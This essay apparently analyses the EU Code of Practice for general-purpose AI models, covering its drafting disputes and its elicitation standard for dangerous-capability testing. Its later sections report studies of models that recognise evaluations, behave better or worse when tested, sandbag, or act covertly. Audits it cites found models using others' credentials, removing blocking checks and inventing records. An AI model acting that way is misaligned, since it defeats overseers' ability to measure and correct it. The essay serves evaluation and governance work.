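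The final text mostly favours the chairs' position. Under a recital, the safety chapter applies to models and not to AI systems, as Microsoft wanted, but the elicitation standard requires tests to match the model's expected use. The third draft put this idea in separate measures on systems and context, and it is harder to overlook in the elicitation standard.

Neither of the two Microsoft papers mentions elicitation by name or asks for changes to Measure II.4.6. The company may have accepted the measure because it already worked that way, or because words such as "appropriate and proportionate" gave it enough flexibility. It may also have had more urgent concerns. Its silence suggests that providers did not expect the elicitation requirements to burden them much, though the silence of one large provider can't show that the whole industry agreed with the measure.

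### Outside testing

Providers fought hardest over a duty to let independent outsiders test a model before release. Under the third draft, this duty would have begun on 2 November 2025 and covered every systemic risk the provider had identified. It would not have applied to models that were "safely derived" from an assessed model or were at least as safe as one already on the market.

Microsoft wanted the Code to encourage outside testing without requiring it. Its legal argument was based on recital 114 of the Act, which refers to internal or independent external testing "as appropriate". It added that the science of evaluation was young, that few outsiders had the necessary expertise, and that nobody had yet developed reliable criteria for judging whether their tests were valid. It concluded that mandatory outside testing would use up limited resources without clearly improving safety.

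The recital supports Microsoft, since it would be odd to list two options and then always insist on both. But "as appropriate" doesn't have to leave the choice to the provider, and the Code could reasonably treat outside testing as appropriate for a new model that may be more dangerous than anything on the market. The shortage of testers was a more practical problem, which the third draft already addressed. A provider only had to make its best efforts to find a qualified assessor, for example through a public call lasting at least two weeks. If it failed, it could still release the model, but had to allow for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk was acceptable.

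Microsoft's alternative would have removed most of the duty. The Code would have encouraged outside testing only if a model posed additional risks, the provider lacked the expertise to assess them itself, and qualified assessors were available. A large developer can nearly always claim to have the expertise. But even skilled in-house experts may share their company's habits and its interest in an early launch, and an outsider may try a scaffold they have not thought of.

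An outside team that gets a few weeks and a restricted interface may record lower scores than the developer, whose engineers know how they trained the model, which formats it handles well and which settings suit it. Evaluators commonly work with limited access, information and time, and their tests may then make a model seem safer than it is. The disputes over access and time therefore mattered as much as the one over the duty itself.

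Microsoft also resisted many of the conditions that would have made outside tests more informative. In February it said a duty to give evaluators sufficient time, engineering support, computing budgets and "non-restrictive" access went far beyond current norms. In April it asked for less emphasis on access to a model's internals and suggested alternatives such as bug bounties, in which companies pay people who report flaws. Bug bounties work well for finding individual failures but are less suited to measuring how capable a model is, because nobody has to run the full set of tasks or report failed attempts.

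Other participants wanted more detail. The chairs reported that many had complained that the second draft did not define relevant expertise, sufficient access or sufficient time. The third draft included longer rules on resources in response. In *Feedback on the Third Draft of the GPAI CoP*, Anselm Küsters of the Centre for European Policy, a German think tank, wrote that the role of external evaluations remained unclear and warned that the Code might merely legitimise what companies already did.

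Providers did win several concessions between the second and third drafts:

- They got until November 2025 to find assessors, because many doubted that enough qualified ones existed.
- They could turn away an assessor who would not agree to protect confidential business information.
- They could choose their own assessors. The second draft had named the AI Office as a possible evaluator, and the chairs explained that they had never meant to give it a necessary role before release.
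- After release, access through an API was enough. This replaced the "non-restrictive access" to which Microsoft had objected.

The final text favours supporters of outside testing on the central question, because it keeps independent evaluation before release as the rule. But its exceptions for sufficiently safe models and for providers that search for a qualified evaluator without finding one leave considerable room to avoid outside testing.

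Microsoft also objected to the list of qualifications for internal evaluation teams, citing a PhD as an example. The third draft would have accepted three years of directly relevant work or the design of a widely used evaluation in place of a PhD. The final Code still expects qualified teams.

### Cost, paperwork and disclosure

Some of the strongest complaints were about reporting. The second draft would have had providers report every six months on whether their safety frameworks were adequate and whether they were following them. Microsoft said this would have safety engineers writing redundant documents. The chairs acknowledged that providers in particular had raised this concern, and they removed the assessment of whether a company had followed its framework and tied updates of Model Reports to material changes.

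Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden* reports that twelve industry associations wrote an open letter calling the third draft an encouraging "but still insufficient" step and its reporting duties still too cumbersome. Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI, had earlier judged in *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that the most intensive requirements were mostly feasible for big companies, though he had other reservations about the draft.

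Microsoft's April paper objected in particular to a report that providers would have had to send the AI Office four weeks after notifying it of a new model. The report would often have been due before training ended and before the most useful evaluations had taken place. This was a strong objection for elicitation, because testers can't elicit a finished model's abilities from an unfinished one. But early forecasts can still help a provider prepare its security in time, which is why the chairs asked for them.

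The outcome was mixed. *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), an unofficial online edition by one of the vice-chairs, lists ten commitments in the final safety chapter, down from 16 in the third draft. None of the ten is a separate commitment to adequacy assessments. However, the final Code brought back a six-month interval, with exceptions, for updating the Model Reports of a signatory's most capable models. Regular updates help with under-elicitation. If updates were required only after a material change, a provider that never looked for better ways to use its model might never notice that it had anything to report.

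Public disclosure was also disputed. In the first consultation, the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA) warned that rigid transparency rules could expose trade secrets or security weaknesses. A full account of how testers elicited dangerous knowledge from a model could also help someone else elicit it. The second draft required companies to publish redacted versions of their frameworks and Model Reports. The chairs considered this common industry practice, but in the third draft they required publication only where it was necessary to assess or mitigate risk, citing closer alignment with the Act.

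The final Code keeps that limit and calls only for summaries, which favours the providers. The Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft, welcomed the better protection of trade secrets (BSA, 2025). The AI Office still receives the Model Report itself. Outside researchers might notice that a provider had used too few attempts or an old scaffold, but they depend on what the provider chooses to put in its summary.

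### Which risks providers must test for

Civil society groups and members of the European Parliament mostly criticised the selection of risks. The third draft required every provider to assess the same four risks as the final Code does. It put risks to privacy, non-discrimination, democratic processes and much else on a second list "for potential consideration".

Seven members of Parliament who had worked on the AI Act wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, objecting that assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become "suddenly entirely voluntary", according to Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, a civil society organisation that took part in three of the working groups, similarly commented that the draft was moving further from the spirit of the Act, from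 transparency and from the protection of fundamental rights.

The chairs replied in their notes that they took these risks seriously, but that other parts of the Act and other laws, such as the General Data Protection Regulation, dealt with some of them better. They had limited the compulsory list to risks specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, which follows the Act's definition of systemic risk. The critics could point to the same definition, because it also refers to negative effects on fundamental rights and on society as a whole. The two sides disagreed about whether such effects come from a model's unusual capabilities or from the way people use ordinary capabilities.

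Microsoft wanted the compulsory list to be even shorter and asked the chairs to remove harmful manipulation, arguing that it depends heavily on the finished product and is hard to measure in a model alone. This is partly true, since a model that holds long conversations and remembers its users may persuade people in ways that a single answer cannot. But it is also a reason for better elicitation, such as testing for manipulation over many turns.

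Neither side got everything it wanted. All four risks, including harmful manipulation, stayed on the compulsory list. The final Code also requires signatories to follow a structured process to identify further systemic risks. This is more than the third draft's list of risks for potential consideration, but less than a duty to assess risks to fundamental rights in every case. This affects elicitation because the duty to elicit covers only the risks a provider has identified. A provider that decides early on that its model poses no systemic risk to elections does not have to test for that risk, however good the elicitation standard is.

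### The complaints about privileged access

In April 2025 two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, accused the Commission of giving large model providers privileged access to the drafting. Their main evidence was that providers had their own workshops with the chairs, while most other participants could contribute only in much larger meetings and in written comments. Küsters likewise saw the influence of major American technology companies in the third draft.

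The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) announced dedicated workshops for providers and for representatives of the member states. It also said that everyone in the plenary could join the working group discussions, and that the chairs planned additional workshops for civil society and for businesses that build on the models. The chairs stressed their independence and the number of contributions they had received: 427 in the first consultation, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second.

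These statements predate the campaigners' report and only partly answer it. The submission figures show that many people could comment, but not how much weight each comment carried. Extra workshops for civil society would have reduced the imbalance, though they came late. There were legal and practical reasons for treating providers differently. Under Article 56(3) of the Act, the AI Office could invite providers to participate in drawing up codes, while civil society, academia and others could "support the process". The chairs also needed to know whether the companies could carry out the proposed measures. Neither reason required giving the others less time with the chairs.

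Not all consumer and civil society groups were hostile. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, had contributed since September 2024 and welcomed the chairs' openness and constructive approach in its *Feedback to third draft of the AI Act's Code of Practice* (2025).

It is hard to tell how much the workshops changed the Code. Several changes in the third draft match what providers had asked for, and the chairs said so about the adequacy assessments. But this does not prove that private meetings caused the changes, because providers made many of the same points in writing. For elicitation, the evidence of undue influence is weak. The chairs removed the hours indicator, as Microsoft would have wished, but they gave a good reason. They later tied the standard to the expected use of the model and moved the definition of "state of the art" away from industry consensus, and a company trying to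 weaken the elicitation standard is unlikely to have requested either change.

### Who signed, and why some did not

Most of the large American developers signed the whole Code. Microsoft thereby accepted a rule on outside testing that it had wanted to make optional. Google also signed, but its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, warned that the Act and the Code could slow down AI in Europe, and named the exposure of trade secrets as one of his concerns.

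Meta refused to sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, wrote on 18 July that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and contained measures that went far beyond the Act. Other companies had complained throughout the drafting that the Code went beyond the Act, so that complaint doesn't explain why Meta alone among the largest American developers rejected the whole Code. Kaplan did not single out the elicitation standard. His argument would also have limited force against that standard if Article 55 itself requires elicitation, because Meta would then have to do much the same work without having signed.

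xAI, which signed only the safety chapter, said that it supported AI safety but considered other parts of the Act and the Code harmful to innovation, and it called the copyright rules an overreach. By signing that chapter, it took on the elicitation standard in full.

In an appendix to the European Commission's third draft, the chairs had also advised the AI Office on keeping the Code up to date. They recommended a full review every two years, with guidance from the AI Office in between. They also wanted a fast procedure for emergency updates in case of an imminent threat of large-scale, irreversible harm, but they had not worked out who would adopt such updates or how, and asked participants for ideas.

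For elicitation, the advice on guidance matters most. Two years is a long time between reviews when a new harness can change a model's score within weeks. The Code can stay current without amendment, because "state of the art" means whatever is at the forefront at the time. But companies will disagree about what that includes, and under the chairs' plan the AI Office would be responsible for telling them.

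## The elicitation standard adopted in July 2025

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake et al., 2025) sets out the elicitation standard in about half a page, in Appendix 3.2 of its safety chapter. The appendix expands on Measure 3.2, which requires signatories to run "at least state-of-the-art model evaluations" of a model's capabilities, propensities, affordances and effects. A propensity is a tendency, such as covering up a failed task. An affordance is something the model's surroundings allow it to do, such as running programs.

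Measure 3.2 lets signatories choose their methods, as long as these suit the model and the risk. Its examples include question sets, red teaming and studies of how much a model helps people with a task. Signatories must also do some open-ended testing for unexpected abilities or behaviour. Appendix 3.2 governs how hard the testers must try.

### The main duty and its definitions

Signatories must evaluate a model with "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation". Their techniques must also be at least state of the art, and must minimise the risks of under-elicitation and of the model deceiving its testers. Because the requirement covers the level as well as the techniques, a provider that uses the best available scaffold with a careless prompt and a single attempt has probably not met it.

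The glossary defines four terms on which the duty depends:

| Term | Definition, in substance |
|---|---|
| Model elicitation | Technical work that systematically enhances a model's capabilities, propensities, affordances or effects, so that testers can accurately measure the full range that "can likely be attained" |
| Deception | Model behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others, including behaviour that evades oversight, such as detecting an evaluation and under-performing |
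| Best practice | The methods that providers of systemic-risk models accept as the best for assessing and mitigating systemic risks at a given time |
| State of the art | The forefront of relevant research, governance and technology, which goes beyond best practice |

The words "can likely be attained" mean that a provider doesn't have to find everything a tester with unlimited time and money could get out of the model. But the provider does have to look beyond the abilities users have already found, because the phrase covers what people could attain.

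The definition of deception includes pursuing a goal of evading oversight, but only as one kind of deception, so the AI Office would not have to show that a model intended to mislead anyone. This makes the definition easier to apply, since nobody has a reliable way to establish a model's intentions.

### Why matching other providers may not be enough

Suppose every provider tests its models' hacking skills with the same scaffold and accepts it as the best method. A university then publishes a scaffold that doubles the scores. The old scaffold is still best practice, because best practice depends on what providers accept, but the new one is probably the state of the art. A provider that keeps the old scaffold could match all its competitors and still fall short of Appendix 3.2.

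The drafters could have set a lower standard for elicitation by requiring only "appropriate" measures, as the Code often does elsewhere. Under the glossary, best practice can be appropriate. Appendix 3.2 does not use the word "appropriate" for elicitation.

Read literally, the definitions mean that a provider could break the standard by using the best method in existence. If every provider adopted the university's scaffold and accepted it as the best, it would become best practice, and the state of the art would have to be something beyond it. Recital (i) of the chapter helps avoid this result. Under it, readers should interpret every measure in light of its purpose, which is to assess and mitigate systemic risks. A method that nobody can improve on serves this purpose however many providers use it.

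The Code sets no deadline for adopting a new technique. A published scaffold may not work as claimed, or may work only for some models, so a provider could reasonably try it on a sample of tasks and reject it if the scores don't rise. The provider could also keep a more efficient method of its own that elicits as much capability, since recital (f) counts more efficient methods with equal or better safety outcomes as advances in the state of the art. A provider that never tries the new scaffold can't rely on either justification.

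### The listed techniques

Appendix 3.2 lists six steps testers can take. They can change the test-time compute, the scaffold, the tools and the prompts, fine-tune the model, and raise rate limits. Rate limits cap how many requests the model accepts in a given time, and raising them keeps a long task from failing for lack of access.

The list begins with "such as", so its items are examples. They would all have been compulsory if it began with "including", which the glossary defines as introducing a required minimum. A provider can therefore leave out fine-tuning without automatically breaching the appendix, but it needs another way to reach the required level.

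Most of these techniques do little about a model that is holding back, although fine-tuning may help and a different prompt may remove a clue that the model is being tested. The glossary adds a few ideas under "internal validity", the requirement that results be accurate within the test itself, including inspecting records of the model's work in detail, varying the strength of prompts, and using techniques that measure or reduce the model's ability to evade oversight.

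### The two minimum levels

Appendix 3.2 also requires signatories to "at least" match the elicitation capability of the misuse actors in their own risk scenarios, meaning the people who might use the model to cause harm. Signatories must "at least" match the context in which they expect people to use the model too, for example with equivalent scaffolds or tools.

Signatories write the risk scenarios themselves under Measure 2.2, so they have considerable control over the first minimum. If a provider's scenarios include only unskilled attackers, it will have little capability to match. However, the scenarios must be "appropriate", and the Code lists the number, capacity and motivation of malicious actors among the possible sources of risk. Its description of cyber offence covers both lowering the barriers for malicious actors and increasing the damage they can do, so a provider that considered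 only beginners would miss much of the second risk.

The expected use covers products that the provider plans or is considering. It also covers products in which others already use similar models, if the provider knows about them and can't rule out a similar use of its own model. This is demanding for a company that sells API access to a model, because it usually can't rule out many uses. OpenAI would not meet the standard if it tested GPT-6 Astra for risk only with ARC Prize's Standard harness, because OpenAI's products preserve the model's reasoning and that harness does not.

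Both are minimum levels, so a provider must still reach the state of the art when the attackers in its scenario are less skilled than its testers. The provider can account for the attackers' lack of skill later, when it estimates the probability of harm. If it weakens the test instead, it won't know what happens when somebody publishes a tool that makes an expert's technique easy for beginners to use.

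### An invented example

In a hypothetical example, a provider tests whether its model can break into a copy of a server running a common business program. The model succeeds in 12% of single attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that ten all fail is 0.88^10, or about 28%, so about 72% of ten-attempt runs contain at least one success.

The provider has decided that a success rate of 50% would be too dangerous without stronger safeguards. The model's success rate is far below this limit with one attempt and far above it with ten. A safety margin would not have corrected the mistake, because the single-attempt result of 12% would have passed even if the provider had lowered its limit to 35% to allow for under-elicitation.

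The scenario determines whether ten attempts is a realistic number. Suppose it describes four people with some hacking experience who want to break into 100 companies that run this program. They have two months, €20,000 for computing power, and a scaffold that anyone can download. An attempt with this scaffold costs €20, so they can afford 1,000 attempts, or ten per company. On these assumptions they would break into about 72 companies, compared with 12 if they made only one attempt per company.

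The provider can now work out what it has to test:

| Fact in the example | Requirement it triggers | Test that follows |
|---|---|---|
| The group has a public scaffold | Match misuse actors | This scaffold or a better one, with the same tools |
| The group can afford ten attempts per company | Match misuse actors | At least ten attempts per task, counting any success |
| The group knows a prompt that gets past refusals | Match misuse actors | The same prompt, or a helpful-only version |
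| The provider sells a coding agent with web access and memory | Match the expected use | The model with equivalent web access and memory |
| Researchers have published a scaffold with which the model succeeds in 20% of single attempts | Use state-of-the-art techniques | The better scaffold, with which ten attempts would succeed about 89% of the time |

Whether the provider must also fine-tune the model depends partly on the type of release. If the provider publishes the weights, the group could spend some of its money on fine-tuning, and the provider would have to match that. If the group can reach the model only through an API that doesn't allow fine-tuning, the duty to match misuse actors doesn't require the provider to fine-tune, though the duty to minimise deception still might.

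This calculation can overstate how much repeated attempts help. If the 12% were an average over 100 different tasks, of which the model always solves 12 and never solves the other 88, ten attempts would still give 12%. The provider should therefore run the ten attempts and not just calculate their effect. Real attackers might also do worse than the test suggests, because a failed attempt can alert the company they are attacking.

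The example also shows how much the result depends on the scenario the provider writes. If the provider had imagined a budget of €2,000, the group could have afforded only one attempt per company, and the result would have stayed at 12%. Elsewhere in the chapter, the drafters were more precise about the attacker. For protection against theft of the model, they defined a group comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. This definition does not govern elicitation, but a provider that guards its weights against such a group would struggle to explain why its misuse scenarios include no similar group.

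### When the standard applies

Appendix 3 applies to the evaluations in a full risk assessment. Signatories must complete one before they place a model on the market, and another when they have reasonable grounds to believe that their reasons for accepting the risk no longer hold. The Code's examples of such grounds include further training, new tools, more test-time compute, serious incidents and material improvements in evaluation methods. A new elicitation technique can therefore require a new assessment even if the provider hasn't changed the model. If a provider's own change requires a new assessment, the provider must finish it before releasing the change.

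Each signatory must also fully assess its most capable models at least every six months. It can skip a model's assessment if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances haven't changed, if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe to an earlier one. It is unclear whether a capability has "changed" when the weights are the same but somebody has published a much better scaffold. The new scaffold should count as a change, since the glossary defines capabilities by what people can likely attain.

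A provider doesn't need to repeat parts of an earlier assessment that are still appropriate. But it has to look at all the versions of a model that together create the risk, including the most advanced versions, their counterparts with few or no safeguards, and any widely used versions.

Between full assessments, Measure 1.2 requires "lighter-touch" evaluations, which do not have to follow Appendix 3. These are quick checks, often automated, that a provider runs at points it chooses in advance, for example after a certain amount of training or before it gives more people access. Building a new scaffold for each check would be wasteful.

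The exemption creates a risk, though, because the results of the quick checks help decide whether a provider does a full assessment. If a quick check under-elicits the model, the provider may never run the better test that would have revealed the problem. The assessment before release limits this risk for new models, and the six-month rule limits it for the most capable ones, but a less capable model could go much longer without a thorough test. A provider can easily reduce the risk by setting the trigger low, so that even a modest rise in a quick check's score leads to a full assessment.

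### Similarly safe or safer models

Appendix 2.2 lets a provider treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for a given risk, which exempts the provider from several duties, including independent outside evaluation. The model qualifies only if the provider foresees no materially different risk scenario and knows of no difference between the models that would materially increase the risk. The model must also score no higher than the reference model on relevant "light-weight benchmarks", apart from negligible differences and minor increases that don't materially raise the risk.

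Under-elicitation could distort the comparison here, because a poor test of the new model makes it look no more capable than the old one. The text guards against this by requiring the provider to have run the benchmarks "pursuant to Measure 3.2", which refers to Appendix 3 and therefore to the elicitation standard. A provider could argue, though weakly, that Appendix 3 covers only the evaluations in a full assessment, and that nobody would call a benchmark light-weight if it needed weeks of work on scaffolds. The drafters had no reason to mention Measure 3.2 if they wanted to exempt these benchmarks from its requirements, and they did expressly exempt the lighter-touch evaluations.

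Giving both models the same setup does not solve the problem. Suppose that both score 20% without a scaffold, but a good scaffold raises the old model to 30% and the new one to 60%. Comparing them without a scaffold would make them look equally capable. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) found this kind of uneven effect when they asked models whether a transcript came from a test or from real use. Five questions that earlier researchers had picked using GPT-4.1 understated the ability of some newer models by up to 0.08, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The same questions worked about as well for GPT-5.4 as questions chosen specially for it. Li and colleagues could not tell in advance which models the fixed questions would suit.

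Under-eliciting the new model is riskier than under-eliciting the old one, because the new model may then be exempted from outside testing when that testing is most needed. Under-eliciting the old model makes the new one look worse by comparison and may lose it the exemption, which is inconvenient but safe. A provider should therefore put most of its effort into the new model, even if that makes the comparison look unfair.

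Another problem is that the reference model may have been on the market before the Code appeared, in which case nobody may have tested it to this standard. Appendix 2.2 requires a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement errors and missing information, but doesn't specify how wide.

### How much effort "minimise" requires

More elicitation effort nearly always raises the score a little. In the invented example, the success rate is 72% with ten attempts, 92% with twenty and 99.8% with fifty. If "minimise" required a provider to continue as long as the score could rise, the provider would never finish.

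The four attackers in the scenario can afford ten attempts per company, so a provider can match them by testing with ten, or a few more to allow for falling prices. The provider needs a different stopping point for improving prompts and scaffolds, and the most natural one is when further work no longer raises the score.

Li and colleagues offer some evidence on where that point might be. They assembled 20 questions, four of them from earlier research, that ask in different ways whether a transcript comes from a test. For each model, they searched all 21,699 combinations of up to five questions for the best one. They chose each combination on one part of the data and checked it on the rest, to guard against picking questions that had done well by chance. In four models from two companies, the gains from adding questions levelled off at about five to seven questions.

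The result partly supports a stopping rule based on levelling off. The researchers varied only one technique, asking questions, and deliberately did not fine-tune the models, so the flat curve doesn't rule out gains from other techniques. A provider should therefore try several kinds of technique before it stops. The state-of-the-art requirement indicates that these should be the kinds that work best at the forefront of the field.

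The duty is also limited by proportionality, since recital (c) ties the degree of scrutiny to the size of the risk. If a model scores 2% against a danger threshold of 50%, and earlier work on prompts has barely changed the score, another week of that work is hard to justify. If the model scores 40%, another week could change the decision on whether to accept the risk. So "minimise" most plausibly means that a provider must continue until more work is unlikely to affect that decision. This reading gives the provider some discretion, but it also requires more work when a result is close to the threshold, which is when a company keen to release its model will be least willing to do it.

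### Testing models that recognise tests

The duty to minimise deception has become harder to fulfil since July 2025, because models often recognise tests. Li and colleagues tested whether 12 models could tell transcripts from 13 benchmarks apart from real conversations drawn from several sources. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on the study's scale, and the newest model from each of the three closed-model companies did best in its family. Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

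These scores come from asking the models directly, so they don't measure how often a model considers the question unprompted or whether it acts on the answer. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes between recognising a test, saying so and acting on it, and the three don't always occur together.

A provider that searches a model's reasoning for the word "test" and finds nothing has only weak evidence that the model hasn't recognised a test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six models with public weights. They could tell test prompts from real ones clearly better than chance using each model's internal activity, though this signal might partly reflect differences in style between test questions and ordinary chats. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's outputs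 contained no sign that it suspected a test, and the internal signal barely predicted which outputs did. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often the developer's own model mentions being tested during safety evaluations and during real use, and warns that the absence of such remarks does not prove that the model is unaware.

#### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Some models behave better when they think they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempts a model to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of runs. Adding a line describing the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the rate to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a few days and used a single environment, and peralice calls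 it very tentative. But if the result holds up, a test that Fable 5.2 recognises would make it look far more honest than it is.

OpenAI found the opposite when its researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how six models behaved in a test of whether they respect warnings and in similar cases from real use of Codex, OpenAI's coding product. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the models wrote in their reasoning that they were in a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

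The explanation seems to be that models often misjudged the purpose of the test. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly inferred that it was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material, perhaps because they mistook the warning for one of those instructions. The test cases matched the real ones only approximately, and six models from one company are a small sample. Still, the finding shows that a provider can't just assume that recognising a test always raises a model's score and correct all scores downward.

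Other research is also mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one study in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models acted covertly, and another in which such changes had at most small effects on open-weight models' answers.

Companies don't always measure how evaluation awareness changes a model's behaviour. Anthropic's safety document for Claude Mythos 5.2 reports that the model's awareness of being tested influenced a choice the model made in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of the size or direction of the change in behaviour. The objection is fair, because without that estimate nobody knows whether the audit made the model look safer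 or more dangerous than it is.

Nearly all this evidence concerns how models behave, not what they are able to do. None of these experiments caught a model deliberately failing a capability test, such as one of biological knowledge. Anthropic warned in its 2026 risk report, as summarised in Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, that models could underperform on tests of dangerous capabilities, either because a person told them to or of their own accord. Sandbagging is therefore a plausible risk, but there is less evidence for it than for the broader problem of models acting differently in tests.

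#### What a provider can do about it

More realistic tests are the most obvious remedy. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes tests built from simulated use. Models showed signs of believing they were being tested about as often in these tests as in real use, unlike in traditional evaluations. This is promising, but such measures can miss models that recognise a test without showing it. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* also notes that stronger models are better at spotting inconsistent tool responses and made-up data, so an environment that convinced one generation may not convince the next. A provider that reuses last year's tests may therefore fall below the state of the art.

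A provider can also measure the effect directly by running the same test with and without a line saying that it is a test, as peralice did. A large difference shows that the model's behaviour depends on whether it detects a test. No difference is harder to interpret, because the model may have detected the test in both cases.

Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can alter that activity to make the model more likely to behave as if a test were real. They did this with a model they had trained to write code in a certain style only during evaluations, and it then used that style less often. But a habit that researchers trained into a model deliberately may be easier to suppress than one that arose during ordinary training. In capability tests, fine-tuning on correct solutions may show whether a model has been performing below its ability, since a large rise in its score after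 very little training would suggest that it already had the ability.

Safety training can make the problem worse. In OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), a new training method cut covert actions by the model o3 from 13% to 0.4% across a set of tests. OpenAI cautioned that the drop might be partly due to models getting better at recognising tests. According to *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk about research with OpenAI on o3, some of the alignment training at least doubled the model's awareness of tests.

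No available method can guarantee that a model isn't deceiving its testers, so the duty to minimise deception can only require effort. At the least, a provider should look beyond what the model writes for signs that it recognises the test, estimate how that recognition changes the result, and widen its safety margin when it can't. It may sometimes have to accept that a test has failed. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a leading model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested. A provider in that position has no result to rely on and should not count the absence of bad findings as evidence of safety.

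### Eliciting a tendency without creating it

The glossary describes elicitation as enhancing a model's capabilities and propensities, which makes more sense for capabilities. If testers can get a model to write a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw), the model can write one, and the effort they needed only indicates who else could do the same. A propensity is what a model tends to do, so if testers train a model to lie and it then lies, they have learned about their training but little about the original model.

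Testers can't rely on observing ordinary use either, because they could miss rare behaviour. If a model deletes someone's files without permission in one of every 10,000 sessions, a test of 100 ordinary sessions has about a 1% chance of catching it, yet at a million sessions a day it would happen about 100 times daily. Testers therefore have to look for conditions that make such behaviour more likely, but tests under those conditions don't measure how often it normally occurs.

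OpenAI uses AI agents as auditors, giving them a lot of computing power to search for bad behaviour in other models. Infobae reports that they found models that had used other people's credentials, removed checks that were blocking their progress, and invented records without telling the user. However, RBC-Ukraine noted in *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* that the findings depend on the auditors' access and resources, and don't show how common the behaviour is in real use. They prove that a tendency exists under some conditions, which helps a provider that wants to fix it but isn't enough for one that has to estimate a risk.

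Starting from real work is a good compromise. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) describes audits that continue a real session from partway through. The researchers then ask another model to judge whether the continuation looks as realistic as the original session, and scan it for signs that the audited model suspected a test. Because the task and its pressures come from an actual user, misbehaviour is less likely to result from an artificial setup. The method still requires suitable sessions, which a provider won't have for a kind of use that doesn't exist yet.

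Appendix 3.2 doesn't explain how to handle this difference, but the duty to match the expected use suggests an answer. When testing for a tendency, testers may vary the task, the tools, the length of the session and the pressure on the model within the range that users could plausibly create. They shouldn't report misbehaviour as the model's own tendency if they told or trained it to misbehave. They should report how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary conditions separately from the worst behaviour they could find, and state how hard they searched for it.

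Misuse is an exception to this rule. Somebody who downloads a model's weights can train it to deceive people, even if it was honest before. The provider therefore has to create the tendency itself when testing for misuse. The result measures what the model can do once an attacker has trained it, and the provider should use it to assess the risk of misuse. It would be misleading as evidence that the model might deceive people on its own.

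## The resources, outside evaluators and reports the Code requires

To meet the elicitation standard, testers need the provider to give them the right version of the model, enough time and enough computing power, and the AI Office cannot check their work without a record of it. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* covers both in the appendices around the elicitation standard and in its measures on risk decisions and reporting.

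### What counts as a rigorous test

Appendix 3.1 requires "high scientific and technical rigour", which consists of internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. The glossary defines all three. (Its entry on rigour refers readers to Appendix 3.2, apparently by mistake for 3.1.)

The glossary's examples of ways to achieve internal validity, or accuracy within the test itself, include using large enough samples, repeating runs under different conditions, keeping test questions out of the training data, and guarding against bias in human grading. Suppose a provider regards a 50% success rate as dangerous and its model solves 40% of the tasks. With 50 tasks, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 26% to 54%, so the provider can't rule out that the model is dangerous. With 400 tasks, the interval runs from about 35% to 45%. But it covers only random error, and a poor scaffold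 would lower the score no matter how many tasks the provider used.

External validity means the result is a fair guide to how the model behaves outside the test. A provider can support this by documenting the test environment, how varied it is, and how it differs from real use. Reproducibility means others can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions. Providers can show it through independent reproductions or peer review, or by securely giving the AI Office their data, code and elicitation techniques.

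The Code requires all three qualities, but these examples are optional. A test can have one quality without another. For example, rerunning GPT-6 Astra on ARC Prize's Standard harness might give much the same score, but that score would still be a poor guide to what the model does in OpenAI's products.

*Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025), from the American research organisation RAND, gives more practical advice. It collects practices that may promote the three qualities, from test design to documentation, with separate suggestions for benchmarks and for studies of how much a model helps people. RAND published these non-binding suggestions two months before the Code.

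### What testers must receive

Appendix 3.4 applies to a provider's own testers and to outside evaluators. A team must combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk, so a test of biological weapons capabilities needs people who understand both biology and language models. The Code's list of qualifications is only indicative, and equivalent research or engineering experience can take the place of a PhD.

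#### Access and information

Testers must get "adequate access" to the model. As appropriate, this includes the version with the fewest safety mitigations, such as a helpful-only model, and four kinds of technical detail:

- **Chains-of-thought**, the model's written reasoning, can help testers tell a refusal from a lack of ability.
- **Logits**, the raw scores a model gives each possible next piece of text, let testers estimate how likely an answer is without asking the same question hundreds of times.
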